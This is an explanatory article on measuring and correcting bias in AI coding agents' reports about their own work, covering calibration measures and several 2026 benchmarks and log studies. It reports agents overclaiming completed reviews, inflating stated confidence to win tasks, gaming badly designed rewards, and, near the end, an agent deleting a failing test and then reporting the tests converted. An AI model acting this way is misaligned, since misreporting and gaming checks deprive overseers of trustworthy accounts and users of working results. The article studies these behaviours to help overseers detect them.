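# Correcting for known bias in AI agents' reports on their own work

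## Self-reports, bias and correction: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser, mostly without a person watching. When it stops, it writes a message about what it did and, if asked, gives a probability that the work is correct. A self-report is any statement by an agent about its own confidence, its progress or whether it has completed its task. Self-reports tend to be too favourable. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found coding agents that put their chance of success at 77% but succeeded 22% of the time. Reporter bias is a systematic gap between what a reporter states and what turns out to be true.

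The overseer is the person or program that hands out the work. An overseer with one agent and enough time can read everything the agent produces. But people now run many agents at once. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, covers parallel sessions, teams of agents under a lead agent, and a 2,000-file migration that a script hands out one call at a time. The overseer of such a job has to decide which pieces to accept and judge how far the project has come, but reading everything would use up much of the time that delegation saved.

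One policy is for the overseer to correct each model's new reports using a record of its past reports and how those tasks turned out. *MARGIN* (2026), a scheme for coordinating several models, does this by multiplying each stated confidence by a learned factor and clipping the result to between 0 and 1. It then weights the models' votes on an answer by the corrected confidences.

The other policy is to set the report aside and ask for evidence. Anthropic advises users to have Claude show the test output, or the command it ran and the result, instead of asserting success. Anthropic's training course *Give Claude a feedback loop* also recommends writing the test before the fix and blocking the agent from editing the test. The two policies overlap, because a record of outcomes exists only if somebody checked some outcomes. An audit is a check of a task's real outcome, made independently of the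 agent's report.

### Two agents and their records

Suppose an overseer knows the outcomes of 100 tasks from each of two agents. Agent A reported 90% confidence on every task and was right on 60. Agent B reported 70% confidence on every task and was right on 70. An agent's base rate is the share of tasks of a given kind on which it succeeds, so A's base rate is 60% and B's is 70%. An overseer who relied only on the reports would wrongly rank A above B.

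Calibration means agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. B is calibrated and A is not. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts reports into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten equal bins and this formula:

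ECE = Σ (reports in bin ÷ all reports) × |share correct in bin − mean confidence in bin|

All of A's reports fall into one bin, so its ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. B's ECE is 0. Manokhin (2026) warns in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* that the number and edges of the bins can change the result, sometimes substantially. ECE figures from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

A discount factor is a number, learned from past outcomes, by which the overseer multiplies a model's stated confidence. A's is 0.60 ÷ 0.90, or 0.67, and its next "90%" becomes 60%. To see what that buys, take the Brier score, the mean squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

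Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Before correction, A's reports score 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33, and nearly all of that comes from the forty failures that A rated 90% likely to be successes. After correction, they score 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24. B's reports score 0.21 without correction.

| | A as stated | A corrected | B |
|---|---|---|---|
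| Confidence | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Observed success | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| ECE | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Correction reverses the choice between the agents, because it lowers A's estimated chance of success from 90% to 60%, below B's 70%. How much this matters depends on the loss from a failed task. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) gives a simple rule for a user who can either delegate a task or do it herself with certain success. If a finished task is worth r, her own effort costs e and the agent's fee is c, she should delegate when the agent's chance of success exceeds 1 − (e − c)/r. If r is 100, e is 50 and c is 15, the threshold is 65%. A user who takes A at its word expects a net 75 per task but gets 45 on average, which is less than the 50 she would net by doing the task herself. Delegating to B would net her 55 on average.

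The project as a whole is an easier matter. The stated confidences for the 200 tasks add up to 160 successes. The corrected ones add up to 130, which is the true number. (An agent that gives no number and just reports a task finished can go through the same arithmetic, with "finished" standing for 100%.)

### Maps other than a single factor

Recalibration is any learned mapping from stated confidence to observed success rate, and a discount factor is the simplest kind. A drawback is that a factor of 0.67 caps A's corrected confidence at 67%, however good A's reasons for confidence are.

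Many methods therefore work in log odds:

log odds of p = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 60% has 0.41, 90% has 2.20 and 99% has 4.60. The scale has no upper or lower end, so after any stretch or shift the result still converts back into a proper probability. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, fitted an S-shaped curve to turn the raw scores of an older kind of classifier into probabilities. The method now goes by the name Platt scaling, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as a logistic regression that learns a scale and a shift. For stated confidences this amounts to:

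corrected log odds = a × stated log odds + b

Temperature scaling, a common relative, keeps the scale a and drops the shift b.

For agent A, a shift of −1.79, a scale of 0.18 or the discount factor would each turn 90% into 60% on its own. At other confidence levels, the three corrections give different answers. If A states 50%, the discount factor makes that 33%, the shift makes it 14%, and the scale leaves it at 50%. A's record contains outcomes at only one confidence level, so the overseer can't use it to choose between these answers. Even at 90%, with 100 outcomes, A's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and the right discount factor anywhere from 0.56 to 0.78.

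The same noise is a reason not to correct B. Manokhin reports that recalibrating classifiers across 30 prediction tasks improved the Brier score by 5.0% on average for XGBoost, which was badly calibrated. It made the score 2.2% worse for CatBoost, which was already well calibrated.

### What correction cannot do

After correction the overseer knows that about forty of A's hundred tasks failed, and has no idea which forty. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the distinction as one between knowing the average error rate and knowing which instances are errors. The ability of reports to separate successes from failures, whatever their general level, is discrimination. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the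 chance that a random correct answer received a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Ties count half:

AUROC = P(success rated above failure) + ½ P(tie)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Since A and B each state the same number every time, both have an AUROC of 0.5. B is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for finding its thirty failures. The same pattern appears in Manokhin's comparison of 21 classifiers, where the one that states the base rate in every case ranks first on calibration and last on discrimination.

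The Brier score mixes the two properties, and a formula from weather forecasting separates them:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, resolution measures how far success rates differ between groups of reports, and uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. For A, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33. Correction removes the 0.09, which leaves 0.24. To get below 0.24 without getting better at the tasks, A would need reports that vary with the outcome.

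Suppose the reports did vary, with 95% on some tasks and 85% on others. Multiplying by 0.67 turns these into 63% and 57%, in the same order as before. Any single map that always rises with stated confidence preserves the order of one model's reports. AUROC depends only on that order, so it does not change. Manokhin states this as a formal proposition that also covers maps with flat stretches. It needs a caveat for those maps, because a flat stretch turns different reports into ties, which can raise or lower AUROC slightly.

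*Pinocchio* (2026), which describes a method for estimating how likely a language model's answers are to be right, applied Platt scaling to each model with about 100 labelled samples. ECE fell and AUROC did not change. In one of the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Platt scaling lowered the ECE of reviewing agents' reports to 0.01, but the AUROC of those reports was 0.58. The corrected numbers would have given an overseer little more than the base rate.

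An overseer can rank one model's reports better by using outside information, such as the kind of task. Say A is right on 80% of bug fixes and 40% of new features, with fifty tasks of each, and always reports 90% confidence. Applying a separate correction factor to each kind of task turns the 90% into 80% and 40%, and raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.71. The gain comes entirely from the overseer's knowledge of the task. An AUROC of 0.71 also falls within the range of about 0.70 to 0.85 that *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* finds for real confidence signals on factual questions. In that paper's simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% still meant discarding 52% of the valid answers at an AUROC of 0.71, and about 28% at 0.85.

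Correction does change the order between models. When the 200 tasks of A and B are pooled and ranked by stated confidence, all of A's work ranks above all of B's, and the pooled AUROC is 0.45, worse than guessing. After correction, B's work ranks above A's and the pooled AUROC rises to 0.55, although each agent's own AUROC is still 0.5. Schemes like *MARGIN* are designed to produce this gain. If A and B answer the same question differently, a vote weighted by stated confidence goes to A, 0.9 against 0.7, while a vote weighted by corrected confidence goes to B, 0.7 against 0.6.

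Agents' stated confidence also needs correcting before it is combined when they agree. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, recalibrate each model's confidence first. Their formula for two independent sources that agree would combine the stated 90% and 70% into 95%, and the corrected 60% and 70% into 78%. Even 78% is too high if the agents drew on the same evidence. For pairs of models that had debated each other, Elahi and colleagues multiplied the combined log odds by a further factor, with a median of 0.65. They too call this factor a discount, but it corrects for evidence counted twice, not for either model's bias.

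### Paying for honest numbers

The overseer could also try to get better numbers in the first place, by scoring the reports and rewarding a good score. The choice of score matters a great deal. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. If the true chance of success is q and the agent states p, its expected penalty is:

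(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest at p = q. With q at 60%, A would pay 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.24 for stating 60%. The plain distance between p and the outcome looks just as reasonable and is not proper. Under it, an agent with a 60% chance pays 0.48 for the honest answer and 0.40 for claiming certainty.

The guarantee assumes that the reporter cares only about the score and cannot influence the outcome. An agent doing its own task can influence the outcome: A could fail on purpose, state 0% and receive no penalty. Training for calibrated confidence therefore has to reward both correct work and honest confidence reports, in the right proportion. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards were gamed, and that accuracy suffered most on the harder questions. Arghal and colleagues add that truthful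 reporting can also fail when the forecaster has a stake in the decision, and that in their setting the user cannot base the agent's pay on its score. The agent collects its fee whenever she delegates, whether or not the work succeeds.

### Where the bias comes from

A's record of 90% stated and 60% achieved could have several causes. The correction is calculated the same way for each, but the remedies differ.

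A may simply be wrong about itself. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that every tested model was overconfident about its chances, though most were better than random at telling tasks they would pass from tasks they would fail. The models' decisions about which tasks to take on were roughly rational given their own estimates. This suggests, but does not prove, that the estimates were something like beliefs rather than claims made to persuade. Recalibration suits this case well because an agent that is honestly mistaken has no reason to resist having its reports discounted. Experience may also help. After failures within the same session, some models became less overconfident and made better decisions, but others did not.

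Or A may have learned to sound successful. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, the reward model, learns human preferences and scores the answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that all the reward models it tested preferred answers with high stated confidence, and that models trained this way were consistently overconfident. Agents that do long tasks can also overclaim, which means they report work or a level of completion that their own record contradicts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. Ignorance of its own abilities is a poor explanation for that claim, since the list of opened files is in the agent's context.

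Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, calls the habit "apparent-success-seeking". Greenblatt conjectures that it comes from training that graded hard-to-check work badly, and doubts that the models set out to lie. When asked directly whether they had completed the full instructions, the models typically admitted at once that they had not. The essay is based mostly on Greenblatt's own use of two Claude models. Smyth and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which they did not test either, but they note that OpenAI itself attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

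The direct way to fix a trained habit is to change the training so that graders see what the agent did and give some reward for honestly admitting failure. OpenAI tried a version of this after o3, but Smyth and colleagues found that its later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of the reviews they had left incomplete. Recalibration also works on a habit, but only until the habit changes, which may happen in the next round of training.

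The last possibility is that A has an accurate estimate of its chances, 60%, but states 90% because it gains by doing so. To isolate this case, Arghal and colleagues told a model its true probability of success on each task and gave it an incentive to get the work. It still claimed high confidence on more than half of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. If the user discounts such an agent's claims, the agent may inflate them further. For example, if the user multiplies A's claims by 0.67 and requires a result of at least 65%, A's usual 90% no longer gets it hired, but a claim of 98% does. The overseer of such an agent needs evidence outside the agent's control, or audits that carry consequences.

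## Controlled tests of how agents report their own success

Checking how tasks turned out is slow in everyday work, so researchers measure a model's bias with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that come with a check. They let an agent work, then compare what it reports with the result of the check.

### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to software projects. The average repair changes 107 lines across four files, and a repair counts as working if it passes a set of tests. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%.

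The estimates came from a second agent, which ran on the same model as the working agent but could only read files. It saw either the task and the untouched code, the record of a run that was a quarter, half or three quarters complete, or the finished patch. Each estimate is therefore a model's report on work done by another copy of itself. The design holds ability fixed and varies only what the second agent sees, but it leaves out any information the working agent might have about its own shortcuts.

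The table gives the average stated chance of success, with the discount factor that would bring it to the true rate in brackets.

| Time of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.50) | 99% (0.22) | 64% (0.42) |
| A quarter done | 67% (0.52) | 87% (0.25) | 58% (0.47) |
| Half done | 63% (0.56) | 80% (0.28) | 37% (0.73) |
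| Three quarters done | 47% (0.74) | 67% (0.33) | 17% (1.59) |
| After the work | 73% (0.48) | 77% (0.29) | 61% (0.44) |
| After the work, told to find bugs | 61% (0.57) | 62% (0.35) | 47% (0.57) |

Of the eighteen averages, only Claude's 17% at the three-quarter mark is too low. If an overseer had multiplied it by 0.44, the correction factor learned from Claude's reviews of finished patches, the estimate would have gone from 10 points too low to nearly 20 points too low.

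The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

How well did the estimates separate good patches from bad ones? Here are the AUROC values, with the 95% intervals that Kaddour and colleagues give:

| Time of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
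|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| After the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After the work, told to find bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

There were only 100 tasks, and as few as 22 successes, so most of these results are compatible with guessing. For all three models, reviewers who had not seen a patch did slightly better than those who had, although none of the differences is significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one of their examples, the reviewer put the chance of success at 45% before the work and correctly named the main risk, an exact setting that the agent would have to know. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer put it at 82%, but the patch failed.

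The drops in confidence partway through the work were mostly not a useful sign of failure. Claude's confidence dropped in 97% of runs and GPT's in 71%, and it dropped about as much in the runs that went on to succeed as in those that failed. Gemini's AUROC did rise between the quarter mark and the halfway mark, from 0.49 to 0.64, but Claude's fell from 0.62 to 0.52.

Asking several models would not have helped much either. In estimates made before the work began, the three models agreed on whether success was more likely than failure for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

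### What a bug-hunting prompt adds

The bottom row of each table comes from a reviewer told to look for edge cases, gaps and failures before giving a probability, rather than to judge whether the patch was correct. These instructions cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. They also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

An overseer deciding whether to use the prompt should ask why it improved calibration. The prompt may lower every estimate by the same amount, which helps whenever the estimates start out too high, but the overseer could make that adjustment herself without the prompt. Or it may lower the estimates for bad patches more than those for good ones, which would give her new information. To distinguish these two cases, Kaddour and colleagues averaged the drop in confidence separately for successful and failed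 tasks.

Asking the reviewer to hunt for bugs lowered GPT's estimated chance of success by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the prompt just made its estimates more pessimistic overall. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's by 8 and 16, so those reviewers seem to have found real faults. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later step would drop the new field from the output and gave it 25%, and the patch did fail. The gap between successes and failures is not statistically significant for either Gemini (p = 0.18) or Claude (p = 0.09), so the prompt probably adds signal, but these results don't establish it.

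Kaddour and colleagues reached an ECE of 0.01 by applying Platt scaling to the ordinary GPT reviewer's estimates. They take this as confirmation that the bug-hunting prompt, which had an ECE of 0.30, added no signal for GPT.

A reviewer that never looked at a patch could have matched that ECE of 0.01 by stating 35% for every task, just as agent B always stated its base rate. This reviewer's ECE would be exactly 0, and its Brier score would be 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23, better than the ordinary reviewer's 0.40 and the bug-hunting reviewer's 0.31.

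Kaddour and colleagues do not report how they fitted the scaling, or whether they tested it on tasks kept out of the fit, which matters a lot for an ECE as small as 0.01. If an ordinary logistic regression is tested on the same tasks it was fitted to, the average corrected confidence equals the observed success rate by construction. And when the reports barely separate successes from failures, the fitted curve is almost flat, so every corrected estimate ends up close to 35%. If the researchers had fitted the curve on 50 tasks and tested it on the other 50, the success rates of the two halves would have differed by about 8 points on average by chance, and the ECE would usually have been at least that large. So 0.01 probably describes the fit to these 100 tasks, and an overseer should expect a larger error on the next 100. Even so, for GPT, spending an extra $0.29 per review gave no better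 estimates than a constant would have.

Kaddour and colleagues also tried taking the higher of the estimates from before and after the work. For GPT, this had the worst ECE of any method (0.44) and the best AUROC (0.68). The same was true for Claude, at 0.46 and 0.65, though its AUROC was only slightly above that of the bug-hunting prompt. An overseer who plans to recalibrate should choose the report with the best AUROC, since recalibration can correct the level of the estimates but not their order. However, with so few tasks, the method with the best AUROC may have come out ahead by chance.

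### Agents that forecast their own work

Barkan had the agents forecast their own success as they worked. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave a final estimate after submitting. All ten models were overconfident, even though the prompt explained that the accuracy of their estimates mattered, not success at the task.

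As they worked, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less so. Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite of the Sonnet models' trend in Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimates fell from 58% to 17% during the task. The two tests differ in model, benchmark and who made the forecast, so it is unclear which difference matters most. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. Kaddour's later test told reviewers to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. Barkan's test told agents how many tool calls they had used and asked them for a number.

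The models' forecasts did not reliably get better at separating successes from failures as they worked through a task. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at this at the end than after the first step. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose and then fell below its starting point, because their confidence climbed quickly on the tasks they would solve and then slowly caught up on the tasks they would fail. Models with extra reasoning did no better than models without it.

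Barkan tested whether models learn from their failures within a session by offering them nine contracts in a row, and found that only some did. Each contract was a short Python task that the model could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting all of them earned nothing on average. At the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%, even though its earlier failures were in the conversation. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat and its acceptance rate much more, to around the ideal 50% by the fifth contract.

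Claude's profits rose because it learned to take fewer jobs, but its AUROC did not rise, so it was no better at picking which jobs to take. In effect, it discounted its own confidence, with the same limit as when an overseer applies the discount. Claude's decisions to accept or decline jobs were also better calibrated than the percentages it stated.

In a separate test on 1,140 short Python tasks, Barkan found that overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, while the GPT and Llama families showed no trend. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the results can't establish whether current models are less overconfident.

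### Agents that report a finished job

Most agents never report their success as a percentage. They write that they have done the job, and a person reads the message and moves on. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to measure how often such messages are false.

Each of its five scenarios gives an agent a folder of files and asks for a one-page brief, including a note on how the agent scoped its review. Three scenarios involve code: a security audit, a check of infrastructure settings and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The other two use a collection of 240 mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog of 519 documents. Each of the eight proprietary models has a context window large enough to hold all the files in any one scenario. These eight ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model ran each scenario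 twenty times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, for a total of 1,140 runs.

Smyth and colleagues used the transcript, which records every tool call and its output, to determine which files the agent had touched. They first listed the lines in each file that appear in no other file of the scenario, then counted a file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in a tool's output. Lines that a subagent read also count, but a filename in a directory listing is not enough.

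This rule is lenient because an agent that sees one line of a long file gets credit for the whole file, so the unread lines never make its claim false. GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs when it had seen 57% of the lines, and the run still counts as complete. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent saw part of every file, it read less than half of the text. An overseer who takes "reviewed" to mean "read through" would count many more reports as false than the benchmark does.

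For incomplete runs, a language model then judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or explicitly claimed to have read everything. Smyth and colleagues call the last two misleading. When they had the judge repeat each verdict eight times, the verdicts were unanimous in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreement was between the two misleading categories, so it doesn't affect the misleading rate. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that a person would classify the runs the same way.

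67.9% of runs were incomplete, and 80.4% of those were misleading. At one extreme, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. At the other, Claude Opus 5, in the same scenario, accessed 87, reported that it had read 74 line by line, and named the unread ones as the main gap in its review.

| Model | Touched every file | Misleading, among incomplete runs | Explicit false claim, among incomplete runs | Complete, among reports with no admitted gap |
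|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 74% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 59% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% | 52% | 51% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 67% | 58% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82% | 74% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% | 58% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85% | 63% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 64% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96% | 56% | 23% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% | 10% | 23% |
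| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90% | 34% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two scenarios) | 0% | 85% | 55% | 0% |
| All runs | 32% | 80% | 53% | 37% |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows what share of the reports that admit no gap came from runs that covered every file. An overseer needs this share to know how much to discount an agent's claim to have finished. The calculation assumes that every complete run was reported as complete. If some were reported as incomplete, the true shares are lower. Excluding Gemini, the shares range from 0.54 for Claude Fable 5 down to 0.20 for GPT-5.6-terra.

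The models also mislead in different ways. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but in 66% of its incomplete runs it didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 always either disclosed the gap or falsely claimed a full review. A filter that detected only false statements would rank Grok as the most honest of the twelve models, even though its unqualified reports were among the least reliable.

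Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each scenario to test whether gaps in an agent's review made its brief worse. Runs that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, runs that stayed silent about a gap missed 42.0%, and runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%. The rates differed because agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, but only 1.8% of the rest.

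Runs that admitted their gaps had the highest miss rate, 76.8%. This is partly because admissions were more common in the proof scenario, where the defects were hard to spot, so the four rates aren't directly comparable. An admission is valuable because it shows that somebody still has to read the rest, but an overseer shouldn't take it as a sign of quality.

In another experiment, six models repeated the five scenarios, once with instructions to use subagents and once with instructions not to. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the share of planted defects that the agents found rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. However, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Reports still became more reliable on average because far fewer reviews were incomplete. By the same arithmetic as in the table, a report that admitted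 no gap described a complete review 48% of the time when the agents worked alone and 69% of the time when they delegated.

Smyth and colleagues caution against applying the rates to other work. They built the scenarios to demand thorough reading, because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they tuned them mainly against Claude Opus. The rates are therefore of little use for estimating how often an agent overclaims in ordinary use, which requires records of real sessions.

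### Short questions with known answers

Reports on factual questions can be much better than this. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 100 trivia questions and had them give a confidence with each answer. After they dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek had an AUROC of 0.956 and an ECE of 0.03, and Claude had an AUROC of 0.937 and an ECE of 0.05. But one model made only nine errors and the other eight, so a couple more confident mistakes would have made these figures much worse.

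An automatic match against the answer key had wrongly rejected seven correct answers, in one case because the model wrote "Hazell" and the key and the answer differed over a first name. A confident correct answer that is marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Likewise, if an overseer's check is faulty, the discount factor will include the check's errors as if they were the model's bias.

How the model was asked also mattered. When Meyer and colleagues showed DeepSeek its own answers in a second call and asked for the probability that each was true, its estimates averaged 78%, although 91% of the answers were right. The model was therefore underconfident under this question, though it had been well calibrated on the same answers under the other one. Rewording the second question moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold, the kind an overseer might use to decide whether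 to accept an answer or check it.

Results are worst when the question invites the model to invent an answer. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, mixed ordinary factual questions with questions about things that do not exist, such as a made-up syndrome. They tested four open-weight models that are small by current standards, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models were moderately confident about facts they got right and most confident about plausible inventions, with AUROC values between 0.28 and 0.36. Applying a discount factor would keep this wrong order. A recalibration with a negative slope could reverse it, turning an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72, but would do harm once the mix changed back to ordinary questions, where higher confidence does go with being right. Mason and Anand attribute the inversion to training that favours fluent text, but they did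 not test this explanation, and it may not hold for large models.

### One bias or many?

A discount factor assumes that a model will exaggerate by about the same proportion next time. The reports in these tests were too favourable, with few exceptions, so the direction of the bias is fairly stable, but its size is less so.

The right discount factor, the number by which to multiply an agent's stated confidence so that it matches the success rate, depends most on the kind of task. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, ran five models on text-based household chores, a simulated web shop and copies of real websites, with 100 tasks in each. At every step the agent stated how confident it was that its next action would help. Matsnev tested how well this predicted success, though it is not quite the same as a forecast of success. With one of the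 prompts, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp completed 71% of the household tasks, 8% of the shopping tasks and 2% of the website tasks. When Matsnev averaged its confidence over the steps of each run, the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and success rate, was 0.09, 0.60 and 0.80 respectively. These figures imply an average confidence of between 60% and a little over 80% in all three settings. The right discount factor would have been close to 1 for the chores and about 0.02 for the websites.

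The change there was mostly in task difficulty, not in reporting. When a model reports roughly the same chance of success on every task, its bias is that number minus its base rate of success, so the bias changes with the base rate. The discount factor then carries the same information as the base rate. An overseer would lose little by ignoring the report and looking up how often the model succeeds at that kind of task.

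How well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures also varies between types of task. With the same prompt, GPT-5.1's final confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 on the shop tasks, 0.85 on the household chores and 0.42 on the website tasks. The website figure was 0.71 when the agent's earlier confidence statements stayed in its context. Some of this variation must be noise, because each figure comes from 100 tasks. On the household chores, the number of steps in a run, which an overseer can read from the log, was a better predictor than the agent's confidence. Failed runs were longer, and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.96.

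In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 30 open-weight models on ten tasks and found that prompt wording mainly changed the level and spread of stated confidence. Cues about attitude, such as praise, raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the models' internal probabilities. Versions tuned to follow instructions were also worse calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287, against 0.191 for the untuned versions.

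OverclaimBench includes an example of sensitivity to prompt wording, although Smyth and colleagues did not design it as one. Claude Opus 5 never used subagents in the main test. In the follow-up, the researchers added a sentence telling it not to use them and to do all of the work itself, which it had been doing anyway. The share of runs in which it touched every file rose from 39% to 72%, and the share of its unqualified reports that were complete rose from 52% to 77%. The added sentence had a larger effect than the difference between most of the models in the table.

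An agent's ratings can also depend on whose work it is reviewing. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own model's patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. All four averages were too high. But if an overseer had learned a correction factor from GPT's reviews of its own patches, applying it to GPT's reviews of Gemini's would have over-corrected them by an amount that depended on how good Gemini's patches were, which is what the overseer wanted to find out.

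A model that is well calibrated in one form of report may be unreliable in another. Claude Sonnet 5 could tell its right trivia answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, but when it left a review incomplete, it claimed a full review 64% of the time.

A correction applies to a particular model, kind of task, prompt and moment in the work, so an overseer needs many checked outcomes. If she has five kinds of task, two standard prompts and estimates at two moments, there are twenty combinations. Checking 100 outcomes for each takes 2,000 checks for a single model, and still leaves about ten percentage points of uncertainty either way. She needs fewer if the bias varies regularly across combinations, for example with difficulty, because outcomes from one can then help to correct another.

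## Records of agents in real use

The tools that run coding agents log every message and action during everyday work, so an overseer could try to learn from these logs how far to trust an agent's reports. Several groups searched such logs in 2026, and all used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions from developers who agreed to have their work with coding agents logged. A session is one conversation between a developer and an agent, and it can contain many tasks and reports. Because the studies share so much data, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had collected its own.

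### Severe overselling

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examines about 8,600 coding sessions for overselling. Some of the sessions came from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is more complete, or better checked, than the transcript supports. For example, it might call an unfinished task done or conceal an error. An agent can oversell without meaning to deceive anyone.

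Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against a written rubric. It listed the agent's claims, looked for evidence in the tool outputs and the agent's reasoning, and decided whether the claims would mislead the user. It marked a case as severe if the misreporting was malicious, was both blatant and persistent, or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live after a false report. While the team refined the rubric, GPT-5.6 Sol argued against each severe verdict, and people reviewed the disagreements.

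In one session, a developer asked an agent to update some integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. One test was failing, so the agent deleted it. In its reasoning, the agent noted the deletion and added that most of the core functionality was intact. It then told the developer that it had converted the integration tests, put a tick beside that line, and listed 16 converted tests for the file that had contained the deleted one.

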